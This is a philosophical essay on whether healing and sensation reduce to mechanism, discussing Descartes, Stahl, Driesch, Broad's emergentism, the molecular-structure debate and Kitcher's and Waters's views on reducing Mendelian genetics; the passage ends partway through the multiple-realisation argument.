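# Whether Healing and Sensation Can Be Reduced to Mechanism

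## What the question asks

Reductionism about living things is the idea that their physical parts, and the ways those parts interact, account for everything they do and everything that happens to them. In the seventeenth century, Descartes tried to explain the beating of the heart and the growth of an embryo by matter in motion alone, and biologists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about how far such explanations can go. Two difficulties are explaining how organisms keep themselves going and heal after damage, and how some of them can feel things.

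A cut finger involves both. It closes over some days, and in the meantime it hurts.

A complete physical account of how the cut closes would begin with the cells, the fluids and the gap in the finger just after the knife slipped. It would then show how their interactions stop the bleeding, fill the gap and produce skin that again keeps blood in and dirt out, and why the growth stops once the gap is full. It would also have to deal somehow with the fact that people call this a repair, but don't call every change in skin a repair.

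Much of the pain seems to call for the same sort of explanation. The blade excites nerve endings, signals travel, the hand jerks back, and the person protects the finger for a week. But the cut also feels a certain way, and a complete account would have to explain why these bodily events feel that way, or why they feel like anything.

### Three meanings of "mechanism"

People often put the question by asking whether healing or pain is "just mechanism", and the word causes trouble. Daniel Nicholson (2012), in *The concept of mechanism in biology*, finds three meanings in biologists' and philosophers' use of it:

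- *Mechanicism* is a thesis about life. Organisms are machines, and the structure and interactions of their parts explain them completely. Its holders also refuse to explain anything in biology by its purpose.
- A *machine mechanism* is the inner working of a machine-like structure, a stable assembly whose parts operate together towards a predetermined result, as in a clock.
- A *causal mechanism* is a step-by-step explanation of how some process brings about a phenomenon.

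Biologists can use two of these senses when discussing the same thing. Cells make ATP, the molecule that carries much of their energy, with an enzyme that has a rotating part. Nicholson points out that the enzyme's "rotary mechanism" refers to its engine-like structure, while "the mechanism of ATP synthesis" refers to the sequence of steps that produces ATP. The step-by-step sense is now the usual one. According to Nicholson, it spread in the early twentieth century, when biologists had become so confident in the machine view that they applied its vocabulary to everything. The physiologist J. S. Haldane complained at the time that his colleagues spoke of the "mechanisms" of bodily activities with no idea what sort of machinery they meant, and called the usage "a mere empty formality".

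Suppose, then, that a biologist works out every step by which the cut closes. She has found a causal mechanism, but she has not shown that a finger is a machine, still less that all organisms are. A philosopher might object that no machine grows and replaces its own parts as skin does. Nicholson, in *On being the right size, revisited*, also argues that organisms differ fundamentally from machines, however useful the comparison is in the laboratory. If he is right, mechanicism is false, but the biologist's account can still be correct. The philosopher C. D. Broad made an argument in 1925 with the same limited reach. He said that machines do not arise without a designer, so anyone who takes the grown organism for a machine must suppose that a god built it. Darwin's theory gave mechanists a possible reply, but whether or not it succeeds, Broad's argument has no bearing on how blood clots.

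One of Nicholson's objections applies more directly to the biologist's list of steps. Carl Craver, a leading philosopher of mechanisms, wrote that a mechanism might make up for a lost part by "healing the part". Nicholson replies that the organism does the healing. He argues that parts below the level of the organism do not organise themselves, and that an account of one process in the body assumes a living body that supplies and orders the materials. He concludes that causal mechanisms are simplified models, not things inside the body, though he admits that most philosophers in the field disagree. The objection counts against treating the steps of healing as self-contained. It does not settle whether the body they depend on is itself more than interacting parts, which is what reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about.

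A mechanism, in the least committal sense, is a set of parts whose activities and arrangement together produce a phenomenon. The matching thesis about life is that living things are nothing more than mechanisms in this sense. This thesis is weaker than mechanicism because it does not require an organism to resemble anything an engineer would build.

### Three kinds of reduction

"Reduction" also has more than one meaning. Ingo Brigandt and Alan Love distinguish three in *Reductionism in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008): a claim about what exists, a policy for research and a claim about knowledge.

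*Ontological reduction* is the claim that nothing exists in a living thing or process except physical things and their interactions. On this view, the healing of a cut finger is simply a very long series of molecular events. Vitalists disagreed, holding that life depends on a special component or on laws not found in non-living matter. Most philosophers and biologists now accept ontological reduction in this form.

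*Methodological reduction* is the policy of studying living systems at the lowest possible level. For example, to learn why some cuts heal slowly, a researcher following this policy compares cells from slow-healing and fast-healing wounds and looks for a molecule that differs between them.

*Explanatory reduction* means explaining a higher-level fact by facts about parts and interactions at a lower level. Ruth Millikan gives a simple example in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The chemist can then derive the cooks' rule from facts about how atoms combine, which imply that sodium bicarbonate and hydrogen ions will form carbon dioxide.

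The claim about what exists does not imply the policy, and the policy does not imply the claim about knowledge. Knowing that a finger consists of molecules does not tell anyone where to look first. If a cut heals slowly because a ring keeps rubbing it, someone searching among the molecules will find many effects of the rubbing before finding the ring. The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued that researchers who use only reductionist strategies systematically overlook relevant features, and he can say this without doubting that organisms are entirely physical.

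Explanatory reduction does not follow from the other two together, either. Even if molecular research were the best strategy in every laboratory, some facts about healing might not be explainable in molecular terms, for instance because they concern what chemically different wounds have in common. Past success is a reason for hope, but it does not guarantee success in the next case. Conversely, a biologist can expect her field to reduce to chemistry eventually and still advise her students not to attempt the reduction yet. Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 account of reduction set the terms for most later debate, thought that premature attempts could hold a science back.

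In *Reduction*, Hüttemann and Love see few if any entailments among the different conceptions of reduction. They also think confusion grows because metaphysicians tend to argue about what a completed science could explain in principle, while philosophers who study working scientists ask what anyone has managed to explain in practice. A failure in practice does not refute a claim about what is possible in principle, though a long run of failures ought to make its defenders less confident.

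### Supervenience and physicalism

The term *supervenience* makes the claim about what exists more exact. One set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy and the original must have the same colours and shapes, so those features supervene on the microscopic ones. The two paintings still differ in who painted them and in what they would sell for at auction, so these features do not supervene on the microscopic ones.

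Like the forgery, a scar is defined partly by its history. If skin with the same molecules in the same places happened to grow on a finger that had never been cut, it would not be a scar. So biological facts supervene on physical ones only if the physical facts include the finger's history and surroundings.

The word "cannot" in the definition can also be stronger or weaker. A law of physics ties electrical conductivity in metals to thermal conductivity, so two pieces of metal cannot differ in one without differing in the other. This "cannot" is only as strong as a law of nature, and if the laws could have been different, so could the connection. Nearly everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in this weaker sense. Even a follower of Descartes, who thinks minds are not physical at all, can accept it if laws tie states of mind to states of the brain. The dispute is over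 whether the connection is stronger, so that a physical duplicate of a person in pain would have to be in pain too, whatever the laws were.

*Physicalism*, the view that everything that exists is physical or is fixed by physical facts, requires the stronger connection. Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, introduces it with David Lewis's example of a picture printed in dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless their dots differ. Physicalists hold that the physical facts fix the biological, mental and social facts in the same way, so no possible world could match ours in every physical respect and differ in some other.

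Philosophers have had to amend that formula in several places. The most serious objection is that someone could accept it while holding that mental facts are distinct from physical facts but follow from them with strict necessity, and such a person does not seem to be a physicalist. So supervenience is necessary for physicalism but may not be sufficient.

Someone can accept both and still deny that biology reduces to physics. For one thing, supervenience guarantees that two fingers alike in every physical respect, including their history and surroundings, will heal alike, but it does not explain how they heal.

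The better-known reason comes from Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), which uses money as its example. Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good, is a generalisation about monetary exchanges. Every such exchange is a physical event, but people may hand over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or sign a cheque. A physical description that covered all these exchanges would be a list of very different alternatives, with no place in any law of physics. Only the vocabulary of economics captures what they have in common. Healing looks rather similar. A tree grows new tissue over a gash in its trunk and a person grows new skin over a cut, with different cells and different chemistry. Philosophers speak of *multiple realisation* when one higher-level kind occurs in many physical forms. A biologist who finds Fodor persuasive can hold that every event in every wound is physical and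 that the physical facts fix all the biological ones, but that physics has no term for what "healing" picks out.

Fodor thought it very unlikely, but not impossible, that every economic or biological kind would match a neat physical one, so he did not consider his argument conclusive. Critics have questioned what exactly it shows. Barry Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, says that Fodor wavers between a point about knowledge and a point about what laws there are, and calls the second "immensely implausible". Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes two claims that reductionists usually make together: that physics can explain every occurrence the other sciences explain, and that it can explain all their laws. The example of money challenges the claim about laws. It gives much less reason to doubt that physics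 could explain one particular purchase, or the closing of one particular cut.

### What full reduction would take

This suggests a standard that applies to single phenomena and does not require biologists to give up their vocabulary. A phenomenon is *fully reduced* when its parts, their arrangement and their interactions explain everything about it.

Heat, as Joseph Levine describes it in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), is the model for reduction to mechanism. People knew heat by its effects before they knew what it was. It warmed the skin, expanded the mercury in thermometers and made some gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules produce these effects, and after that, Levine writes, "there is nothing more we need to understand". The cook's rule about baking soda can also be reduced in this way.

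The standard does not require an explanation of the fundamental laws. As Levine notes, the strength of gravity may simply be a brute fact, and no one thinks the explanation of falling bodies is worse for it. At least for healing, though, the standard is stricter than it looks. An explanation of how a clock works can take the arrangement of the gears as given, but an explanation of how a cut finger heals can take as given only the arrangement the knife left behind, because it has to explain how the old arrangement returns.

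Jaegwon Kim set out a procedure for meeting such a standard, which Hüttemann and Love summarise. It is to define the phenomenon by its causal role, find what fills that role, and explain how it does so. Doing this for the closing of the cut looks hard, but in a familiar way. In Levine's example of pain, which is very nearly a cut finger, a sharp piece of metal pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite certain nerve fibres, and the person pulls away. That explains how pain warns and protects. But it seems to leave out why the firing of those fibres should feel like pain, when nothing about the firing makes that feeling fit it better than some other. David Papineau uses water to describe the same contrast in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*. People who learn that water is H₂O do not go on to ask why there is water wherever there is H₂O, but people who learned that pain was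 the firing of certain fibres would probably still ask why there is pain wherever those fibres fire.

So it may be that healing can be reduced to mechanism and sensation cannot. David Chalmers makes a similar distinction between life and experience in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He argues that explaining life means explaining how a system reproduces, adapts, metabolises and so on. In his view, someone who accepted all of those explanations and still asked about life would be making a conceptual mistake, but someone who still asked about experience would not.

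Both halves of this are open to challenge. Levine thought materialism requires its holders to make every phenomenon intelligible in physical terms, but he did not think the gap he had found showed materialism to be false. Some physicalists deny that they need to give any such explanation. Chalmers defines "function" in a footnote as any causal role in producing behaviour, not what something is designed to do. A biologist who thinks clotting is *for* stopping blood loss, and that this is part of what makes it healing, may not agree that an account of causal roles explains everything about the cut.

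## Vitalism, emergence and the claim that life is mechanical

### Descartes and Stahl

In *L'Homme*, a treatise of 1633, Descartes explained digestion, breathing, reflexes and the circulation of the blood without supposing that a soul ran them. He thought these functions followed from the arrangement of the organs, as the movements of a clock follow from its weights and wheels. Beyond that, the body needed only heat from a fire in the heart, which was the same kind of fire found in lifeless things. Nicholson (2010), in *Organism and Mechanism*, points out that Descartes meant the comparison literally. Organisms were machines, though God had made them far better than any craftsman could. When Descartes wrote about life itself, he mentioned only animals with hearts, so he had no account of what keeps a tree alive or how it heals a wound in its trunk.

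Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and chemist who died in 1734, observed that living bodies last for decades, while corpses made of the same perishable material decay within days. He reasoned that something must prevent the decay, and he called it the *anima*, or soul. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stahl, Georg Ernst*, he held that the soul preserves the body by controlling its motions, above all the circulation of the blood and the removal of waste. In his view, when someone falls ill, the soul starts the bodily processes needed to restore health, and the doctor's job is to help when these falter. Stahl argued that the soul can direct recovery without the person being aware of it, just as someone who jumps over a ditch intends to get across but is not aware of controlling each muscle.

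Stahl accepted that bodies contain mechanisms but considered them the soul's instruments. In one of his examples, the wheels of a watch push one another whether or not it tells the right time, but only a watch that keeps time has a goal as well as a mechanism. Similarly, a festering cut obeys the laws of chemistry just as a healing one does.

Stahl was right to ask why the body's motions so often serve its health, but he did not explain the steps by which the soul brings this about. To account for how an immaterial soul could move a body, he declared that motion was immaterial too, which mostly restates the problem. He also told doctors that detailed anatomy and chemistry were of little use to them. Leibniz, who carried on a long dispute with him, also wanted to allow for purposes in nature. But as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Leibniz-Stahl Controversy* explains, Leibniz took the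 living body to be a machine of infinite complexity, and he expected chemistry to help medicine.

### Vitalists without a life force

Historians often call Stahl a vitalist, but the word came later. Wolfe (2022), in *Vitalism*, traces it to the medical faculty at Montpellier, whose dean, Charles-Louis Dumas, used it in the 1790s for the school's own doctrines. The Montpellier doctors thought the idea of an all-controlling soul was no use in medicine. Most of them wanted to describe how the organs of a body depend on one another, not to find a life force. One of them, Louis de La Caze, wrote in 1755 that in a living body "at every moment effects become causes and causes in turn become effects".

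Later writers have used the word "vitalism" much more broadly. In *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought*, Wolfe complains that scholars have applied it to William Harvey, Hume and even Adam Smith. He would keep it for theories that treat the difference between living and non-living things as crucial. That definition still covers people who disagreed about nearly everything else. If vitalism means that life depends on a special component or on special laws, many of the Montpellier doctors were not vitalists, and evidence against a life force does not count against their views.

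### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

The best-known scientific case for a special component came from embryos. In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux published an experiment on frog eggs that had divided into two cells. He killed one cell with a hot needle and left it where it was. When the other cell survived, it usually grew into the left or right half of an embryo. Roux concluded that the first division had already limited each cell to building its own side. He saw some of these halves fill in the missing side later, but he attributed that to a separate process of repair.

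Hans Driesch, who came from Roux's school, tried something similar with sea urchin embryos in the early 1890s. He separated the first two cells by shaking the embryos hard in sea water, so no dead half remained attached. He expected half-larvae, and at first each cell did divide as if it were still one of a pair, forming a ball with one side open. But the ball then closed and grew into a complete larva, smaller than usual. Driesch later got whole larvae from single cells of four-cell embryos. He also squashed embryos under glass, pushing their cells out of place, and they still developed normally after he released them.

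Driesch thought this ruled out any machine. He reasoned that a machine inside the egg would need a definite arrangement to build a larva with different parts in different places. If the machine were divided, neither half would keep that arrangement. He also argued from heredity. All the eggs in an ovary descend by division from a single cell, so the machine would have had to divide thousands of times and remain complete each time. He concluded that something outside space directs development, and he called it an *entelechy*, a word he took from Aristotle. As Wolfe describes it, the entelechy uses the body's physical and chemical forces without being one of them.

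Developmental biologists now explain Driesch's larvae without a vital force. Each cell of the early embryo carries a complete genome and copies it before dividing, so both new cells receive a complete copy. This answers the argument from heredity, but it does not by itself explain the whole larva, because cells with the same genome grow into very different tissues.

Part of the explanation is where the egg divides. A sea urchin egg contains different molecules at its top and its bottom, and these influence what the cells there will become. The first two divisions both run from top to bottom, like cuts that quarter an apple through the core, so each of the first four cells gets material from both ends. The third division runs around the equator. If an experimenter separates the top four cells from the bottom four at that stage, the top ones typically form a hollow ball with no gut, so not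 every half of an embryo can develop into a complete larva.

The other part is signalling, in which cells in the embryo release molecules that change what their neighbours become. One such protein, Nodal, helps to mark out the side where the mouth will form. It promotes its own production and that of an inhibitor that spreads further, so a high level of Nodal in one region keeps the level low elsewhere. Half an embryo can set up this pattern again at half the size. Contact between cells also explains Roux's result, because his surviving frog cell was still attached to a dead one and developed as if it still had a partner. When J. F. McClendon removed one of the two frog cells entirely in 1910, the remaining cell could produce a whole embryo.

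All of this is still a mechanism in the least committal sense, though it is not much like a clock. Driesch's experiments refuted the view that an embryo is a single set of components with fixed places from the start, but he wrongly thought that a mechanist could hold no other view.

In 1925, C. D. Broad replied to Driesch in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* that the smallest piece anyone can cut from an organism may contain a huge number of similar microscopic structures, each very complex. If so, cutting the embryo in half need not cut the machinery in half. Wolfe reports that the philosopher Moritz Schlick objected in the same year that if the physical conditions at the start already contain all the causes of the outcome, a non-spatial go-between has nothing left to do. Driesch would hardly have accepted that premise, because he argued that he could find no physical structure that accounted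 for the outcome. Biologists did more damage to his case by finding such structures.

### Broad's three theories

Broad thought that mechanists and vitalists were talking past each other, because neither side had set out the possible views. He began with a more general question. Clocks, salts and cats each behave in their own characteristic ways, and there are three ways to explain such behaviour by what a thing contains and how its parts fit together. Applied to life, they give three theories:

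- *Substantial vitalism*: living things contain a special component, such as an entelechy, that non-living things lack.
- *Emergent vitalism*: living things contain only ordinary materials, but nobody could deduce how these behave in an organism from how they behave elsewhere.
- *Biological mechanism*: living things contain only ordinary materials, and their behaviour could in theory be deduced in this way.

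Broad did not object to special components in general. Chemists appeal to them constantly, as when they say that silver chloride differs from table salt because it contains silver and not sodium. But chemists had isolated many elements, so they could reasonably suspect the existence of one they had not yet isolated, whereas no one had ever isolated anything like an entelechy. Some groups of atoms, such as CH₃, cannot exist on their own, but chemists know what these groups consist of and can move them from one compound to another to see how the properties change. No one can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse and watch the corpse revive. And if an entelechy is not in space, it is hard to understand what it would mean for a body to be a compound of matter and entelechy.

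Broad also suspected that people liked entelechies because they imagined them as humble minds that managed growth and digestion. He argued that even the most skilled physiologist could not design a human body, so a mind that did would have to be more like a god. Broad called substantial vitalism unsatisfactory but not impossible. He thought many people had accepted it only because they disliked mechanism and had not noticed emergent vitalism. He added that even if Driesch had refuted mechanism, this would not have been a reason to choose entelechies over emergence.

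His formal statement of emergence concerns a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R, which he wrote R(A, B, C). The whole has emergent properties if three things are true:

1. All wholes with parts of these kinds in this kind of relation have certain characteristic properties.
2. A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is different.
3. No one could deduce the characteristic properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

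A mechanist accepts the first two statements and denies the third. The first statement means that the parts and their arrangement completely determine what the whole does, so an emergent vitalist can agree that two cuts with the same parts in the same arrangement will heal alike. Life then supervenes on the physical, at least as a matter of natural law. But for the emergent vitalist, that law is a brute fact that no one could have worked out in advance.

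Broad's example of a mechanistic whole is a clock. Someone who has never seen one can work out exactly what it will do if they know how it is put together and how springs and rigid bodies behave in general. Besides knowing about each part, they need a rule for combining the parts' effects. For a clock, people have learned that rule from other things. Without such a rule, knowing how each part behaves alone is not enough. For example, two taps may each fill a tank at a known rate but fill it more slowly than the sum of those rates when both are open, because they share a pipe.

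So far as Broad knew, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have no rule for deducing the properties of silver chloride. The chemist would have to examine a sample, and the resulting law would apply only to silver chloride. Broad suggested that an organism might be a compound of compounds, related to its chemicals as silver chloride is to its elements. If so, physiologists would have to study living bodies to discover the laws that govern them.

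Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks, so that a failure to deduce a property could not be due to a lack of time or cleverness. The archangel could deduce the properties of silver chloride without a sample if chemistry is mechanistic, but would have to observe one if those properties are emergent. Broad thought that even if chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could not deduce the smell of ammonia.

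Critics soon objected that people learn the laws of motion from experience too, so Broad had no reason to treat them differently from the laws of chemistry. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, agree. But the objection seems to miss Broad's point, since he said himself that no one could deduce the rule for combining two forces from the behaviour of each force alone. He was contrasting a rule that people had tested on very different kinds of wholes with one that held for only a single substance. Physics could still undermine his example, because someone might find a general rule that also covers silver chloride.

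Broad found no strong argument either way when he considered only how a grown organism works. He preferred emergent vitalism because of the question of origins. He had argued that machines need a designer, and emergent vitalists could avoid the designer by saying that matter naturally tends to form organisms but not machines. He admitted that this was vague.

### What happened to his examples

The general rule for chemistry arrived almost at once, with Schrödinger's equation of 1926. For any molecule, the equation uses an expression for total energy called the *Hamiltonian*, which adds up the kinetic energy of the electrons and nuclei, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and the repulsion among the electrons and among the nuclei. The only facts about silver and chlorine it includes are the number of electrons and the charges and masses of the nuclei. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz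 London used the new theory to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. An archangel could now learn the rule from hydrogen and apply it to silver chloride, which Broad had said no one knew how to do.

Molecular biologists did something similar for life, though less completely. Broad gave reproduction as an example of a property that might be irreducibly vital. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, in which each of two strands can serve as a pattern for making the other. Later that decade Arthur Kornberg's laboratory copied DNA in a test tube with an enzyme from bacteria. By Broad's definition, this copying is behaviour in a non-living whole. Copying DNA falls far short of deducing how a whole animal reproduces. But if biological molecules obeyed special laws inside organisms, we would expect them to behave differently outside, and in many cases they behaved much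 the same.

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British emergentism, the movement to which Broad belonged, had made no philosophical mistake and fell because of advances like these. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this account of its decline. They point out that critics in the 1920s were already calling the idea of emergence incoherent, and that the logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science, objected to accepting unexplained facts with "natural piety". Many people at the time thought quantum theory *supported* emergence. Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biology had to take the existence of life as an elementary fact that no one could explain. As late as 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl described the reduction of biology to quantum physics as a "risky and speculative guess".

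They make a good case about why the movement declined, but that case has little bearing on whether Broad's examples survive, and they expressly set aside McLaughlin's further claim that the doctrine is false. Bohr was also writing twenty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. By 1966 Crick was predicting that only cranks would be vitalists in future, and Daniel Dennett has since used vitalism as a warning to people who think consciousness is beyond explanation.

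### Whether anyone has deduced the shape of a molecule

The chemical case is not quite settled, however. Broad himself mentioned acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain the same atoms joined in different ways. Such substances, called *isomers*, have exactly the same Hamiltonian, since it lists the particles and not their arrangement. Scerri's *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* describes this as a long-standing reason to say that no one can strictly derive molecular structure from quantum mechanics.

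In practice chemists use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, so chemists treat them as fixed in chosen positions and solve the equation for the electrons alone. In theory they could compare the energies of every possible arrangement of the nuclei, but they usually start from arrangements already known from chemistry. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, objects that the calculation then assumes the structure it should explain.

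Molecules that come in left-handed and right-handed forms raise a further puzzle. The theory gives the lowest-energy state of such a molecule, when isolated, as (L + R)/√2, an equal combination of the left-handed form L and the right-handed form R that is itself neither. Yet chemists always find one form or the other. Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that this is an instance of the measurement problem, the general difficulty in quantum mechanics of explaining why observers find definite results when the equation yields combinations. They say the same about isomers and conclude that whatever solves the measurement problem will also solve the problem of structure. Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, agree that the measurement problem is relevant but call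 this conclusion too optimistic.

A recent calculation answers part of Hendry's complaint. Lang and colleagues worked out the structure of D₃⁺, a molecule with three nuclei of heavy hydrogen and two electrons, without holding the nuclei still. They got the triangle that experimenters observe. *The emergence of molecular structure from quantum theory* (2026) concludes that structure can be predicted from quantum theory in practice as well as in principle. That seems right for this molecule, but three identical nuclei have no second isomer, so the result doesn't test the harder case of molecules that do have isomers. For those, the same paper suggests that a single Hamiltonian can still have solutions that describe each isomer. Some further fact, such as how someone prepared the sample, would then determine which one is in the flask.

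How much of this helps Broad depends on whether the arrangement of the atoms in a molecule is given or has to be deduced. His formal statement takes this arrangement, the relation R, as given, and one general rule then covers the properties of both acetone and propionaldehyde. His archangel starts only with the structure of single atoms. Broad thought that if chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could work out from this which compounds the atoms form and what structure a compound such as ammonia must have. The dispute over molecular structure is about whether he could, but biological mechanism hardly depends on the answer. Broad was clear that a mechanist about organisms need not be a mechanist about chemistry, because the deduction may begin from the chemical compounds in the body and the properties they show outside living things. A biologist explaining how a scab forms can take the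 shapes of the molecules from chemists, even if Hendry is right about how chemists arrived at them.

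## Whether biology can be derived from physics and chemistry

Broad asked whether someone could deduce what an organism does from how its materials behave elsewhere. In the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers of science asked a similar question about whole theories, namely whether the laws of biology follow from the laws of physics and chemistry.

### Nagel's model and Schaffner's correction

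In Ernest Nagel's 1961 account, a theory is a set of statements that includes laws, and a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its laws follow logically from the lower-level theory. They rarely follow directly, because they contain terms that the lower-level theory lacks. The gas laws, for example, use the term "temperature", which is absent from the mechanics of molecules. Nagel therefore allowed extra premises, which philosophers call *bridge principles*, to connect the two vocabularies. With a premise linking the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, physicists can derive laws about gases from mechanics. Like most philosophers of science of his time, Nagel held that deducing a law from more basic laws also explains it.

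Kenneth Schaffner noticed a problem with applying this to genetics. Older theories usually contain some false statements, which can't follow from true ones. In the late 1960s he proposed that the lower-level theory only has to entail a corrected version of the higher-level one. He also took bridge principles to state identities, such as that a certain gene is a certain stretch of DNA. Schaffner thought biologists were already reducing classical genetics, which explains how traits pass from parents to offspring, to the chemistry of DNA and proteins. They had not finished, but he thought a complete derivation was possible in principle.

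The correction makes the model more realistic but also vaguer. Michael Ruse and David Hull objected that a heavily corrected theory may be a new theory that has replaced the old one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* explains. Schaffner required the two versions to be "strongly analogous", but he did not specify how similar they had to be.

### Mendel's second law

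*1953 and all That* (Kitcher, 1984) tests the model on Mendel's second law of inheritance. Pea plants carry their genes in pairs and pass on one of each pair in every pollen grain or egg cell. Suppose one pair has a version for round peas (A) and one for wrinkled peas (a), and another pair has a version for yellow peas (B) and one for green (b). According to the law, the version a pollen grain gets from one pair doesn't affect which it gets from the other, so it is equally likely to carry AB, Ab, aB or ab.

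Mendel's law of independent assortment is false as he stated it, because two genes close together on the same chromosome are usually inherited together. A reductionist who follows Schaffner would restrict the law to genes on chromosomes from different pairs. Even this version has exceptions, but Kitcher did not object to treating it as an approximation.

The reductionist now needs a bridge principle for the word "gene". The obvious candidate is a molecular description that fits all genes and nothing else, but Kitcher argued that there isn't one. Genes have many different lengths, and for any given length there are stretches of DNA that are not genes. A gene also can't be defined as whatever lies between a chemical "start" signal and the next "stop" signal, because cells do not copy every gene into the RNA from which they make proteins. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one regulatory region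 serves as a place for a protein to attach, which stops the cell from copying the genes next to it. A thing's history may also help determine whether it is a gene, as it does for a scar. Kitcher imagined atoms coming together by chance to form an exact copy of a fruit fly gene, and thought we might hesitate to call the result a gene.

Defining "gene" by listing the exact structure of every gene that has ever existed or will exist would not let a reductionist derive a law about genes, because the law also covers the indefinitely many genes that might have arisen but didn't. A looser bridge principle is easy to find, such as that every gene consists of DNA or RNA. But the reductionist would then have to derive the law from a principle about how *all* pieces of DNA and RNA get into pollen and eggs, and no such principle exists.

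Biologists can describe particular genes in molecular terms. In 1990 Bhattacharyya and colleagues traced Mendel's wrinkled peas to an extra piece of DNA in a gene for an enzyme that helps to build starch. Schaffner gave a similar account of dominance, in which one version of a gene masks another. He described two DNA sequences and the protein that results when an organism has two copies of one, two copies of the other, or one of each. His description explains why one particular version is dominant over another. But dominance can come about in chemically different ways, so his description does not define dominance in general, as deriving a general law would require.

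Kitcher also doubted that the law was worth deriving. Once geneticists knew that genes lie on chromosomes, they could work out the odds for any organism directly from the behaviour of its chromosomes. Much of their research was on how genes are arranged on a single chromosome, which the corrected law does not cover.

### Chromosomes or molecules

Kitcher argued that even if someone found the bridge principles and derived the law, the derivation wouldn't explain it, because biologists already have the right explanation, which is about chromosomes. Before a cell divides to form pollen or eggs, its chromosomes line up in matching pairs. The division sends one member of each pair to each new cell, and how one pair separates has no effect on how the others do. So genes on chromosomes from different pairs are inherited independently.

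The same odds would result if someone took two pairs of playing cards and randomly dealt one card from each pair into each of two boxes. The odds depend only on things coming in pairs and on something separating each pair independently, whatever the things consist of and whichever force separates them. Kitcher pointed out that gravity could do it. A molecular derivation would describe the bonds that form and break in cells, but would leave out what these events have in common with every other case of pairing and separation. Kitcher accepted that chemistry answers further questions, such as how the cell builds the threads that pull the chromosomes apart, but denied that adding those answers would improve the original explanation.

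A reductionist might reply that the molecular account only seems worse because people cannot keep track of all its details. *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992) attributes a similar objection to Alexander Rosenberg, who held that Kitcher had shown reduction to be impossible only because of our intellectual limitations. Kitcher had tried to answer this in advance by arguing that even a being who could follow every molecule would need the idea of a pair-separating process to see why the odds are what they are, and that molecular biology has no such category.

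Kenneth Waters replied to Philip Kitcher in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990). By then philosophers were using the supposed failure of reduction in genetics as a model for other subjects. Patricia Churchland compared it with her view that neuroscience will eliminate present-day psychology, while Patricia Kitcher inferred from it that psychology will remain autonomous. Waters thought both relied on a mistake about genetics. He rejected the assumption that replacing one unified account with several molecular ones always loses some of the explanation, since the "gory details", as the debate came to call them, sometimes explain more.

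Waters also argued that classical and molecular genetics share a principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* illustrates with fruit flies. When Thomas Hunt Morgan's collaborators crossed red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, all the offspring had red eyes. To explain this, the geneticists did not need to know what a gene is. They assumed only that parents pass on copies of genes and that a difference in a gene causes a difference in eye colour, in a given genetic background and environment. Molecular biologists later found that such genetic differences are differences in DNA sequence, which can alter a protein and through it the eye. On this account, the molecular gene fills the role of the classical gene, which is a kind of reduction even without a definition of "gene" or a derivation of Mendel's laws.

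Kitcher seems to be right about the law itself, but his case is weaker for its exceptions. How often two genes on the same chromosome separate depends on *recombination*, in which paired chromosomes swap pieces before the cell divides. Sahotra Sarkar has argued that the study of chromosomes never fully explained how or why recombination happens, and that molecular biology filled this gap. So a geneticist may need chromosomes to explain why the odds are equal, but molecules to explain the exceptions.

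### The argument from multiple realisation

Kitcher's point about pairing is an instance of the more general argument that Fodor illustrated with money. Sober sets it out in three premises:

1. Higher-level sciences describe properties that are multiply realisable and that provide good explanations.
2. If a property is multiply realisable at a lower level, the lower-level science cannot explain what the higher-level science explains well, or explains it only feebly.
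3. If higher-level sciences provide good explanations of things that lower-level sciences cannot explain, or explain only feebly, then reductionism is false.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Hilary Putnam supported this premise in 1975 with the example of a wooden board that has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one, and the sizes and shapes explain why. Putnam thought an enormously long description of every particle in the peg and the board would be a "terrible" explanation, if it was one at all, because other particles in the same shapes would have given the same result.

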